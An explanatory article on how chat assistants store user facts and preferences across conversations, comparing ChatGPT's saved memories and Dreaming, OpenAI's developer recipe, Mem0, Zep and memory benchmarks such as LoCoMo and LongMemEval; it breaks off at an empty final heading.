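# Structured note-taking as external memory for chat assistants: storing user facts and preferences across conversations

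## What a chat assistant forgets and how notes help it remember

Structured note-taking lets a chat assistant remember facts about a user across conversations. A language model writes short notes about the user, for example that she is vegetarian, moved to Lyon in March, or wants answers without bullet points. A program stores the notes outside the model and adds some or all of them to the model's prompt when the user next opens a chat. Two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, already kept lists of user facts when *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested them in August 2024. Researchers still disagree about who should write the notes, when, and in what form, and there is a case for keeping very few of them.

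### Why every session starts from nothing

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that in most deployed systems the weights no longer change, so a conversation leaves no trace in the model. What a user says on Monday affects that day's answers only because the text of the chat is part of the model's input. A new session (one conversation, from opening a chat to leaving it) on Tuesday starts with the same weights but without that text. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes such systems as "stateless between tasks by construction". According to the survey, this is also convenient, because a designer who has checked the current prompt doesn't have to worry about old text.

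Instructions, notes and the current conversation all have to fit inside the context window, the limit on the input's size. Developers measure it in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and that providers bill for, each roughly three quarters of an English word. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) traces the window's growth from between 512 and 2,048 tokens in early models to between 128,000 and a million in later ones, with Llama 4 Scout reaching 10 million. The application sends the whole input again with every message. Notes often go in the prompt prefix, the text that the application places ahead of the conversation each time.

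An application with a million-token context window could resend every past conversation instead of keeping notes. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compares the two strategies and gives the usual reasons for hesitating to resend everything. Resending 100,000 tokens with each message costs money, even after the discount that providers give for repeated prefixes (prompt caching), and models often do worse when the relevant sentence is in the middle of a long text. A history that keeps growing will also eventually exceed any window.

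### Writing, storing, reading

Two lines describe what all note-taking systems do. Let U be a session, M the memory store before it, and M′ the store afterwards:

M′ = W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The writing step W produces new notes from the session and the old notes. When the user later makes a request U′, the retrieval step R chooses the relevant notes, and the model G reads them with the request and produces the answer y. For example, a user might mention a nut allergy while asking for help with an email to a restaurant. W should add the allergy to the notes. When the user asks for a birthday cake recipe three weeks later, R should retrieve that note and G should leave out the almonds. A failure at any of the three steps gives the same bad recipe, so it is hard to tell from the recipe which step failed.

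W extracts notes from the conversation and consolidates them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) breaks consolidation down into summarising, removing duplicates, resolving contradictions and sometimes deleting. According to the same survey, a single bad write can spoil many later steps because each new store builds on the old one. A note can also be correct when W writes it but become outdated later, such as when the user moves house.

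Notes affect the assistant's replies only through the text that retrieval returns, so a note that isn't retrieved has no effect. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) uses this to distinguish external memory from further training, since the model's weights don't change. A user can also read, correct or delete a note, which nobody can do with a weight.

Retrieval usually rests on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's set-up, which uses the open-source framework Mem0, is typical:

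1. A small model, GPT-5-nano, reads the history in segments of at most 8,000 characters and writes out single facts.
2. An embedding model turns each fact into 1,536 numbers, and a database stores them.
3. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and fetches the 20 facts whose numbers lie closest.
4. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, answers from those facts.

On histories of about 101,600 tokens, GPT-5-mini read only about 1,046 tokens of notes per question.

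### Four design choices

The model that writes the notes can be different from the model that answers, as in Mem0. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both jobs and trains it with rewards. When the final answer suits the user, the model is also rewarded for the note-writing that led to it. In a third arrangement, the answering model includes commands to save or look up memories in its own output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) traces this approach to MemGPT.

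How often W runs varies, from every turn of the conversation to once per chunk of several weeks of chat. Writing early makes a note available at once, while waiting gives W more evidence to distinguish a passing mood from a settled preference. Either way, as Jiang and colleagues stress, W runs before anyone knows what the later request will be, so it has to keep what might matter.

The form of the notes may be the most contested choice. Systems store single facts, daily summaries, one running profile, graphs of people and their relations, linked documents, or the plain transcript. Fu and colleagues write that a complete history preserves detail but leaves the model to find the relevant exchange, while a compact record is quick to read but may lack a qualification that turns out to matter. Wu and colleagues reduce this trade-off by separating the text the system searches from the text the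 model reads, so a system can search short extracted facts and then give the model the original exchange.

How much to read back depends partly on the size of the store. Jiang and colleagues cap theirs at 2,048 tokens and read all of it, so they need no retrieval step. Fu and colleagues put a small core file and the most recent notes into every prompt and let the model search for the rest. The right amount also depends on the model. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse once the retrieved text passed 3,000 tokens, whereas GPT-4o was still improving beyond 20,000.

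### From chatbots with summaries to prompted notes

The idea of giving chatbots notes is older than ChatGPT. In 2021, leading chatbots such as Facebook's BlenderBot cut off their input at 128 tokens, or about a hundred words. *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (Xu, Szlam and Weston, 2021) introduced Multi-Session Chat, a dataset for studying conversations that continue across sessions. Paid crowdworkers played assigned characters and chatted over as many as five sessions, pretending that hours or days had passed in between. After each session, crowdworkers summarized the important personal points, and the next players relied mainly on those summaries. Xu and colleagues then trained a model to write the summaries. After each turn, it wrote either a sentence to keep or nothing. In the human data, 42% of turns had no note.

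They measured the benefit by perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the words people wrote. The benefit was largest at the start of a session, when people return to earlier topics. For the opening of the second session, perplexity was 9.96 with no history, 7.55 with the earlier dialogue, 7.44 with machine-written summaries and 6.98 with human-written ones. In live chats, crowdworkers rated a model with stored summaries 3.65 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for a model that read up to 1,024 tokens of raw dialogue and 3.14 for plain BlenderBot.

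Some of that advantage came from the summaries being shorter. By the fourth session, the raw dialogue exceeded the 1,024-token limit for 80% of responses, while the summaries always fitted. Context windows are now about a thousand times larger, so notes need another justification. The dataset is still in use, and *AgentMemBench* (2026) draws 50 conversations from it.

Two years later, *MemoryBank* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used prompting alone to get notes from a general-purpose model. The system stores the dated dialogue and prompts the model to summarise each day's events and the user's "personality traits and emotions". Further prompts merge these daily texts into an overall summary and portrait of the user. In a new conversation, the system searches the stored turns and summaries by embedding and adds the best matches to the prompt, along with the overall summary and portrait.

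MemoryBank also has an optional rule for forgetting, after the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

R = e^(−t/S)

Here R is retention, t is the time since the memory last came up, and S is its strength. S starts at 1 and rises by 1 with every recall, which also resets t to zero. Two units of time after its first mention, a memory's retention is about 14%. Two units after its second recall, when S is 3, retention is about 51%. The rule, which Zhong and colleagues present as exploratory and highly simplified, favours memories that come up often, so an assistant may forget an important fact that is rarely mentioned, such as a nut allergy. Zhong and colleagues tested the system with 194 questions about ten days of conversation, in which ChatGPT had played 15 invented users.

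### How researchers test memory

Later tests are larger, and much of the evidence comes from four of them. Most use a model judge, a language model that compares each answer with a reference and marks it right or wrong.

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a set of conversations between pairs of model-driven characters. Each conversation runs for up to 32 sessions, and human annotators corrected the transcripts. The version in common use has 1,986 questions about facts, dates and links between sessions, based on ten conversations of about 16,600 tokens each, according to *AMA* (2026). Many papers, including *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), drop the adversarial questions and report on the remaining 1,540. Maharana and colleagues scored answers by their word overlap with the reference, but later papers often use a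 model to judge answers.

LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own chat history. Wu and colleagues made each history by hiding the relevant sessions among unrelated chats, and it runs to about 115,000 tokens in the short version and 1.5 million in the long one. The simulated user mentions facts indirectly, for instance by asking about car insurance instead of announcing a new car. The questions cover single facts, combinations of sessions, dates, changed facts and things the user never mentioned. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human experts more than 97% of the time.

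Tavakoli and colleagues objected that stitched-together sessions are too easy to tell apart. Their test, BEAM, has 100 model-generated conversations of roughly 100,000 to 10 million tokens, each following a continuous storyline. Each conversation comes with 20 questions covering ten abilities, including noticing contradictions and following preferences. Annotators split the ideal answer into criteria, and a model judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. Questions about the order of events are scored by rank correlation instead.

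PersonaMem v2, from Jiang and colleagues, covers 1,000 invented users who reveal their preferences mostly indirectly, in histories of 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. Its 5,000 questions come in two formats. The multiple-choice format gives four sensible options, only one of which suits the user. In the open format, three model judges score the reply.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same test. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit measured Mem0 at 57.68% on LoCoMo. Fu and colleagues measured it at 80.32%, but they used newer models to write notes and answer questions, a different judge, and the shorter question list. LoCoMo's conversations also fit easily into a modern context window, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a system handles histories that don't fit.

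Reciting a fact is easier for a chat assistant than acting on it unprompted. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) reports that recall of isolated facts held up as dialogues grew longer, but performance collapsed when a model's answer had to be consistent with something the user had implied earlier. BEAM and PersonaMem v2 partly test this ability. All four tests rely on invented users, but a successor, *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), uses anonymised records of real activity.

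### Five views of what to keep

Disagreement over the four design choices has settled into five broad positions.

- Write facts as they come. A model picks out single facts during the conversation and files each one as a separate note, as Mem0 does.
- Rewrite a profile in the background. Between conversations, a model revises one description of the user, so that new evidence changes the picture instead of lengthening a list.
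- Let the model organise its own memory. Fu and colleagues give the model ordinary documents and leave it to group, link and revise them.
- Keep the conversations and search them. The system stores what people actually said and looks it up by embedding or with a keyword formula such as BM25, so no detail disappears at the writing stage.
- Store less. Ding and colleagues list private notes that leak between users and stale notes that override fresh evidence among the dangers of persistence, and the surest protection against a harmful note is never to have written it.

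## Writing down single facts during the conversation

A list of short, separate facts is the simplest memory a chat assistant can have, and that simplicity is the main argument for it. Each note records one fact, such as "Is vegetarian" or "Owns a coffee shop". A user can read the whole list in a minute, find a wrong line and delete it without changing the others. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) describes this kind of user control, and the software developer Simon Willison (2024) called the design "delightfully simple".

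Such a list is also short enough to load in full. Fifty sentences of a dozen tokens each come to 600 tokens, so an application can put all of them in the prompt prefix and skip retrieval. This avoids a source of error, because a search can miss a relevant fact that doesn't resemble the question. *Thinking Ahead* (Chopra, Chintalapudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is thinking of joining a sports league and once mentioned knee pain from running. A search for notes similar to "sports league" may well miss the note about the knee. In the paper's method, a model imagines the user's next steps and searches for notes relevant to each one. On a test built from questions of this kind, this method found nearly three times as many of the needed facts as the best competitor. The questions were chosen for being hard to search, so the result doesn't show how common they are.

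Each fact can also be traced to something the user said. If an assistant wrongly treats someone as vegetarian, the user can look for the line that records this and the remark it came from, whereas a blended profile may have no such line. When ChatGPT later began to draw on past chats in general, Willison complained that hidden context could change the output. He had to rerun an experiment because the model had picked up his location from earlier conversations.

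### ChatGPT's saved memories

OpenAI began testing the feature with a small group of users in February 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces "Memory" feature for ChatGPT Plus users* (2024), all Plus subscribers outside Europe and Korea had it by 29 April. Free users got it in September.

ChatGPT's memory relies mainly on two passages in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation. Willison got the model to print the first, which describes a tool called "bio". The model stores a note by sending it in a message to this tool. The second passage, the "model set context", holds the stored notes in later conversations. The security researcher Johann Rehberger examined it in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* and found a timestamp with the notes. So in the writing step W, the model decides during a chat to store a note,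 and the retrieval step R returns the list without searching it.

The user can ask the model to save a note, or the model can pick up a detail by itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for help with the toddler's birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. OpenAI also steers the model away from noting sensitive details, such as health, unless the user asks it to. This precaution is sensible, but it means that a user with a nut allergy may have to ask for a note about it if she wants cake recipes without almonds.

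Since September 2024, ChatGPT has shown a "Memory updated" notice when it saves a memory, and users can open their list of memories from the notice. This lets them catch a mistake while they still remember what they said. However, OpenAI doesn't link a memory to a particular chat, and a memory remains after the chat it came from is deleted.

OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes the list as the legacy version, which some users can still choose over a newer summary that updates itself. Depending on the plan, users can also search and sort the list or go back to earlier versions.

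### OpenAI's recipe for developers

OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization* (2026) is a tutorial with working code for a travel assistant. It differs from the ChatGPT list mainly by separating lasting facts from temporary ones. The developer stores everything about the user in a single state object. This object includes a profile with fixed fields, such as home city, airline status and seat preference, which a company can fill from its own customer records. It also includes two lists of free-text notes, one for the long term and one for the current session. Each note has text, a date and up to three keywords.

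When the assistant starts, the program adds the profile and the long-term notes to the system prompt. The profile is written in YAML, a plain-text format of names and values, and the notes are a bulleted Markdown list. OpenAI prefers this to searching past conversations because search depends on how the user phrases things and can miss that a user has since overridden a preference.

The model saves a note by calling a function named save_memory_note. A note must be durable or carry a label such as "this trip only", it must affect what the assistant would recommend, and the user must have stated or confirmed it. The model may not save guesses, passport numbers or payment details. It also may not save anything that reads like an instruction, because notes end up in the system prompt, where the model could treat a stored sentence as an order from the developer.

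In the sample run, the user already has a note that he usually prefers aisle seats. He asks the assistant to remember that he is vegetarian, then asks for a window seat "this time" because he wants to sleep. The model saves both as session notes and marks the second as applying to this trip only. At the end of the session, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, reads the session notes and the existing long-term notes and writes a new long-term list. It is instructed to drop anything temporary, merge duplicates, keep the newer of two conflicting notes and invent nothing. The new list includes the vegetarian note but not the window seat request.

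Until the session ends, the aisle note and the window note are both in force. OpenAI settles the conflict with an order of precedence:

1. The user's latest message overrides everything.
2. Session notes override long-term notes.
3. Long-term notes are defaults.

The window preference therefore applies to this flight, and the aisle preference applies again on the next. This order of precedence may be the most useful part of the recipe, because an old note that is wrong does little harm as long as the user happens to mention the subject.

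OpenAI calls consolidation the most sensitive and error-prone stage, and its own sample contains errors. After the user said he was vegetarian, the session note read "Vegetarian (prefers vegetarian meal options when traveling)". Consolidation cut this to "Prefers vegetarian meal options when traveling", which turned a fact about the person into a preference about travel meals. It also dropped "usually" from "usually prefers aisle seats". Neither change matters much for booking flights, but an assistant that also suggested recipes would need to know that the user was vegetarian.

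The sample code also has a few faults. It loads only the six most recently updated long-term notes. The sample user has six after this session, so the next new preference would push the oldest one, his preference for high floors, out of the prompt. In time the same could happen to an allergy. Moving stable preferences into the profile, as OpenAI recommends, would prevent this. The program also omits the dates when it prints the notes, although the model has instructions to prefer the newer of two conflicting notes. And if GPT-5-mini returns malformed output, the program appends every session note to the long-term list, including the one about the window seat. These faults are easy to fix, and a developer can find them by reading the notes, which is an advantage of plain text.

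### Mem0's four operations

Having a model rewrite the whole list works while the list is short. Mem0 keeps its facts in a searchable database and compares each new fact only with similar stored facts. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that runs after each message and reply.

A model first extracts facts from the new exchange. To make sense of a remark like "I'm going there in July", it also reads the ten preceding messages and a summary of the whole conversation, which a separate process refreshes from time to time. For each extracted fact, the system then looks up the ten stored facts with the most similar embeddings. The model reads these next to the new fact and picks one of four operations:

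- ADD stores the new fact, because nothing in the store means the same.
- UPDATE replaces a stored fact with a fuller version.
- DELETE removes a stored fact that the new one contradicts.
- NOOP, short for "no operation", changes nothing, because the store already has the fact or doesn't need it.

Together these operations keep the store short without any effort from the user, but in Chhikara and colleagues' pseudocode, DELETE removes the old fact without adding the new one. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco and the model picks DELETE, the store ends up with neither city. An implementation could avoid this by following every DELETE with an ADD. The model might instead pick UPDATE, which would save the new city but overwrite the old one.

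Mem0 has since stopped overwriting and deleting facts. Its *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) reports that overwriting sometimes erased important parts of the original fact, and deletion sometimes removed information that mattered later. It uses the same example of a user who moved from New York to San Francisco. She may still talk about her old neighbourhood, and an assistant needs both facts to know that she means New York. The new version makes a single model call, which can only add facts. According to Mem0's developer guide, both the old and new facts stay in memory, and retrieval should put the current one first.

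Mem0's test scores rose with this release, though several other parts changed at the same time. With the add-only design, the system has to decide what is true now each time it answers a question, rather than when it stores a fact. On the million-token version of BEAM, contradictions were the new system's weakest category, at 35.7%. Other developers have made similar choices. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes APEX-MEM, which only appends facts and works out changes when a question arrives, and TOKI, which keeps overridden facts in an audit record.

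### Zep's dated facts

A store that keeps old facts needs a way to mark them as old. Zep, a commercial memory service, gives each fact a start and end time. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph in which the points are people, places and things, and each line between two points is a fact. In the example "Kendra loves Adidas shoes", from Zep's *Context Graph overview*, Kendra and the shoes are points, and "loves" is the line that joins them.

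Zep can store four timestamps for each fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when Zep recorded it, and when Zep marked it as expired. The distinction between the first two and the last two matters when a user reports something late. If she mentions in September that she moved to Lyon in March, the fact holds from March even though Zep recorded it in September.

A model works out the dates from the message and the time the user sent it, so "two weeks ago" becomes a calendar date. A fact stated in the present tense gets the day of the message as its start date. If the conversation gives no date for a fact, the model leaves the date field empty, and it has instructions not to guess from related events.

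When a new fact arrives, a model compares it with related facts already in the graph. If two of them contradict each other and their periods overlap, Zep applies a simple rule:

t_invalid(old fact) = t_valid(new fact)

The old fact stops being valid when the new one becomes valid, but both remain in the graph. This lets Zep retrieve where a user lived in February even after she has moved, an example from *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026).

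Zep also stores the original messages and links each fact to the message it came from, so a developer can show the user the remark behind a note. ChatGPT's list has no such links. The graph takes time to build, however. Chhikara and colleagues, who work for a competitor, found that searches often failed immediately after they added a conversation to Zep, but the same searches did considerably better several hours later. Such a delay would matter to a user who corrects a fact and opens a new chat straight away.

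A system can also date its facts without a graph. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DimMem* that plain facts lose the time, cause and purpose of what the user said. Each note in their system is a self-contained sentence with separate fields for time, place, reason, purpose and keywords, and a pointer to its source in the conversation. When two notes overlap, a model merges them, lets the newer one supersede the older, or keeps both.

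On LoCoMo's questions about time, GPT-4.1-mini scored 81.6% with these notes and 68.2% when it read the full conversation. Merging and superseding raised overall accuracy only slightly, from 80.5% to 81.4%. LoCoMo has no separate category for facts that change, so it may be a poor test of this step.

### One user, three sessions

An invented example with three conversations shows how the rules differ. On 12 May 2026, a user asks for quick dinners and says she is vegetarian. On 3 June, she asks for help with a July trip to Singapore, repeats that she is vegetarian, and then gives the dates, 6 to 12 July. On 20 September, she asks for a recipe and mentions she has started eating fish. The table shows what each system's rules could plausibly leave in the store.

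| System | After 12 May | After 3 June | After 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's saved memories | Is vegetarian | Is vegetarian; is travelling to Singapore in July | Is vegetarian; is travelling to Singapore in July; has started eating fish |
| OpenAI's recipe (long-term notes) | Is vegetarian | Is vegetarian | Eats fish |
| Mem0, 2025 rules | Is vegetarian | Is vegetarian; is travelling to Singapore 6–12 July | Is travelling to Singapore 6–12 July |
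| Mem0, 2026 rules | Is vegetarian | Is vegetarian; is travelling to Singapore 6–12 July | Is vegetarian; is travelling to Singapore 6–12 July; has started eating fish |
| Zep | Is vegetarian (from 12 May) | Is vegetarian (from 12 May); trip to Singapore (6–12 July) | Is vegetarian (12 May–20 September); trip to Singapore (6–12 July); eats fish (from 20 September) |

Under Mem0's 2025 rules, the model uses all four operations here. In May it chooses ADD for the diet. In June it chooses ADD for the trip, NOOP when she repeats that she is vegetarian, and UPDATE when she gives the exact dates. In September it treats eating fish as contradicting being vegetarian and chooses DELETE. If the program follows the pseudocode exactly, the only note left is about a trip that ended ten weeks earlier.

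OpenAI's recipe never has a stale trip note, because consolidation drops anything that concerns a single trip. But if she comes back on 10 June to book a hotel, the assistant no longer has her plans. The state object can store past trips, but the sample code doesn't add them to the prompt.

The recipe's September note also leaves out that she still doesn't eat meat. The rule that the newer note wins removed the only line that implied this. A more careful note, such as "Eats fish but no meat", would have kept that fact, so the result depends on how the model words the note.

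Suppose she opens a fourth conversation in October and asks for a dinner idea. With OpenAI's recipe, the part of the prompt prefix that describes her would look roughly like this:

```
profile:
  home_city: Lyon
  tone: concise and friendly

GLOBAL memory:
- Eats fish.
```

After the first two sessions, the last line would have been "Is vegetarian". ChatGPT's list goes into the prompt with little change, so its row in the table also gives the prefix after each session. In October, with timestamps, it would look something like this:

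```
2026-05-12  Is vegetarian.
2026-06-03  Is travelling to Singapore in July.
2026-09-20  Has started eating fish.
```

Zep searches its graph and returns the most relevant facts, up to 20 in the tests that Rasmussen and colleagues ran on LongMemEval. It could return all three here:

```
FACTS
User is vegetarian (Date range: 2026-05-12 - 2026-09-20)
User travels to Singapore (Date range: 2026-07-06 - 2026-07-12)
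User eats fish (Date range: 2026-09-20 - present)
```

A capable model could probably infer from ChatGPT's list that she now eats fish but not meat. Zep's version clearly shows that the trip is over, but it may be slightly worse on the diet. Its dates record that "is vegetarian" ended, but not that part of it is still true, so a model could suggest chicken.

### Weak cues and stale notes

All of this assumes that the model writes the note. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post about the successor to saved memories, acknowledges that the original feature depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a July trip to Singapore. People don't usually give such cues. Someone who asks for tofu recipes every week may never say that she is vegetarian, which leaves the model with nothing obvious to save.

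Saving more facts doesn't necessarily help. Mem0 gives the example of someone who orders pad thai from the same restaurant every Friday for two months. A fact store could hold eight correct records of these orders and still not record that the user likes Thai food. OpenAI's recipe has the same gap by design, since it accepts only what the user has stated or confirmed. The resulting memory will contain fewer wrong guesses, but it will also miss preferences that are plain from the user's behaviour.

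Other notes are correct when the model writes them but become false later. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has come home from Singapore and asks for takeaway that is still open. The assistant recommends 24-hour restaurants in Singapore. The user never contradicted the note, so a rule that changes notes only when the user contradicts them would not have corrected it. OpenAI's remedy is "dreaming", a background process that revises what ChatGPT remembers.

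A note with an end date of 12 July can stay in the store indefinitely without misleading a model that has today's date in its prompt. Chhikara and colleagues pasted LoCoMo conversations into ChatGPT and asked it to save memories with timestamps, but most of the memories had none. On questions about time, answers based on these memories scored 21.7%, compared with 55.5% for Mem0 and 58.1% for a version of Mem0 that stores facts in a graph and marks outdated ones as invalid. The test was somewhat unfair to ChatGPT, which normally writes its notes over weeks of use rather than from a single long paste.

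Rasmussen and colleagues tested Zep on LongMemEval against models that read the whole history. With GPT-4o, Zep raised accuracy on questions about time from 45.1% to 62.4%, and on questions about changed facts from 78.2% to 83.3%. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it raised accuracy on time from 36.5% to 54.1% but lowered accuracy on changed facts from 76.9% to 74.4%. They suspect that weaker models have trouble interpreting the dates. Changed facts are only one of six question types in a 500-question test, so the differences there probably reflect only a few questions each. The gains on time are easier to trust because they are large for both models.

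The answering model has to do much of this work itself. *Beyond Dialogue Time*, a 2026 paper on a rival system, points out that Zep stores dates but doesn't use them when it searches, and argues that systems of this kind therefore recall facts from the wrong period. A question about this summer's plans could bring up last summer's, and the model would have to use the date ranges to tell them apart.

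Dates also depend on what the user mentions. Suppose she says she has a new job in Marseille but doesn't say she has left Lyon. No message contradicts her old address, and Zep's model is instructed not to infer dates from related events, so "lives in Lyon" gets no end date. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* describes a newer test, STALE, for implicit conflicts like this one. It also describes CUPMem, a system that tries to catch them when saving a new fact by searching for other stored facts that the new one may affect.

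## Rewriting a profile of the user between conversations

Between conversations, a model can review past chats and existing notes in the background and revise a single description of the user. It can then connect a new job in Marseille with an old address in Lyon, or reconsider a note about a trip the user no longer mentions. An assistant that takes notes only during a conversation has to judge each remark as it comes up, so it may miss the connection and has no occasion to revisit the note. ChatGPT has used background revision in some form since April 2025, and since June 2026 its memory has relied mainly on this process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming".

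### Why wait until the conversation is over

A model that reads two months of chats together can detect habits that no single chat reveals, such as ordering pad thai on Fridays or asking for tofu recipes every week. OpenAI now compares using saved memories to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

The extra evidence also helps the model resolve contradictions. When a vegetarian mentions that she has started eating fish, a model that writes notes during the chat must decide at once what to do with the old note. A model that rewrites her profile a few weeks later may also see four requests for fish recipes and none for meat, which makes it much clearer what has changed.

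Some notes go out of date without any contradiction, simply because time passes. When the writing step runs on one session at a time, M′ = W(U, M), the store changes only if there is a session U to process. A background process is closer to this:

M′ = W(U₁, …, Uₙ, M, t)

Here U₁ to Uₙ are the user's past sessions and t is today's date. A new date is enough to change the result, so the process can correct a note even if the user hasn't opened the app for a month. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. When the user later asks for takeaway, ChatGPT suggests restaurants near the user's home in California.

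Other designs can handle the trip too. OpenAI's recipe for developers drops it at the end of the session, and Zep gives it an end date. Rewriting keeps the trip as a piece of history, and the answering model doesn't have to work out from a date range that it has ended. For the invented user who gave up strict vegetarianism in September, a good background process might produce this profile by late October:

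```
Lives in Lyon. Prefers concise, friendly answers.
Was vegetarian until September 2026. Now eats fish but no meat.
Went to Singapore in July 2026.
```

None of the fact lists for the same user made both the diet and the trip this clear. But she never said "no meat" after she took up fish. The model inferred it, and the profile doesn't distinguish that inference from what she said.

### What users found in the 2025 version

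In the first version of dreaming, which OpenAI now calls V0, ChatGPT kept its list of saved memories and added information that a background process had drawn from the chat history. OpenAI explained little of this at the time, so users investigated for themselves. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) at first guessed that the model searched old chats while it answered. Rehberger's investigation suggested that ChatGPT instead maintained a detailed summary of past conversations, updated it frequently and put it in the prompt at the start of every new chat.

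Willison got ChatGPT to print his own summary with a request that other users had been sharing. It had four headings:

- "Assistant Response Preferences" covered how he likes the model to answer. He asks for theatrical characters, such as a highly dramatic pelican, but expects practical content underneath. He also often asks for recalculations or other sources to check a result.
- "Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights" had long paragraphs on recurring subjects, including his software work and the energy use of AI, with the months in which he had discussed them.
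- "Helpful User Insights" recorded personal facts, such as his home in Half Moon Bay, California, his birdwatching and his cooking.
- "User Interaction Metadata" was mostly statistics. It gave the age of his account, his device and the share of his conversations that went to each model. It also counted 25% of his last 121 messages as "good interaction quality" and 7% as bad.

A model can misquote its own prompt, so a printout like this is weaker evidence than documentation from OpenAI. Still, it matches what Rehberger found, and a model is unlikely to have made up so many specific numbers.

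The summary supports part of the case for background writing. Hardly anyone would ask an assistant to remember that they like to double-check figures, but the habit is useful to know and appears only over many conversations. Willison had worried that one silly chat might have too much influence, but after reading the summary he granted that the model had "quite good taste" in what it kept.

The summary also had weaknesses. It called him "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans", and he protested that he has other interests. People's chats with a chatbot are a skewed sample of their lives, and summarising more chats doesn't remove the skew. The summary may also have been partly out of date. The personal facts he published from it in May 2025 are all dated between June and October 2024, although the section on topics ran to April 2025.

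His main complaint was that the summary gave him too little control. He had asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, and the picture included a large "Half Moon Bay" sign that he hadn't asked for. When he asked why, he got the reply that the sign suited the photo and that he had mentioned being there. He could have found and deleted a saved memory about his home town, but with the summary he could turn the whole feature off or archive individual chats to exclude them. He wanted memory that stayed within a project, so that jokes in one wouldn't affect work in another, and OpenAI added that option in August 2025.

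### The 2026 version

OpenAI concedes that the first version was never good enough to work without saved memories. On 4 June 2026 it began releasing a new version, Dreaming V3, to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. Dreaming V3 replaced the list of saved memories as the basis of ChatGPT's memory. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with sections on subjects such as work, hobbies and travel.

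OpenAI has explained what the process is for in much more detail than how it works. Its announcement doesn't cover how often the process runs, how many old chats it rereads, or whether it rewrites the whole profile each time. Other accounts guess at how it works. Chaudhary's *How OpenAI's Dreaming V3 Rewires ChatGPT's Memory from the Ground Up* describes "relational embeddings" that link pieces of information, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't support this.

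OpenAI tested three abilities, and its examples show what each test involves.

Factual recall requires the model to use something the user told it earlier. In one example, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash metering with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check which parts fit together. If the user's camera, waterproof housing and two kinds of flash are stored in memory, it can name a suitable trigger and warn that probably no single trigger will work with both flashes.

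Preference following requires the model to act on a preference without a reminder. If a vegetarian asks for meal ideas, the suggestions should be vegetarian. OpenAI also counts instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again", and facts that imply a preference, such as living near San Francisco, which should make recommendations local. In a sample trip plan for Singapore, ChatGPT takes into account that the user likes wildlife photography, quiet dinners and strong air conditioning. It includes a day of wildlife parks and ranks crowded food halls last.

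The third test uses questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed, like the request for takeaway after a trip.

| Test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming | 2026: new dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Preference following | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Time-sensitive answers | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

OpenAI presented these results as charts, and The Decoder reports seven of the nine figures. Rocky (2026), in *ChatGPT Memory Gets a Major Upgrade*, confirms that the 31.4% belongs to 2024. The 55.3% comes from Chaudhary, and the 9.4% comes from AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*. The 9.4% is the least certain number in the table because the same article wrongly claims that there was no 2025 figure for that test.

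The most striking improvement is on time, where correct answers rose from fewer than one in ten to three in four. This fits the argument for background writing, since a list that nobody revises should do worst on questions of this kind. The first version of dreaming brought the larger gain in percentage points on all three tests, but the two releases removed almost equal shares of the remaining errors. Each removed a little under half of them for recall and time, and about 35% for preferences. The use of preferences seems to be improving more slowly than the recall of facts, and ChatGPT still fails to follow preferences in more than a quarter of cases.

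The results are weaker evidence about why memory improved. Digital Applied's *ChatGPT ‘Dreaming V3’ Memory* (2026) points out that OpenAI released neither the test questions nor the method. If a newer model answered the questions each year, some of the gain came from that model, not the notes. Paying users also got more memory capacity with the 2026 release, which alone could have helped. OpenAI compared dreaming only with its own earlier systems. A model that searched the old chats directly, or read all of them, might have done as well or better.

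### Claude's summaries and Anthropic's agents

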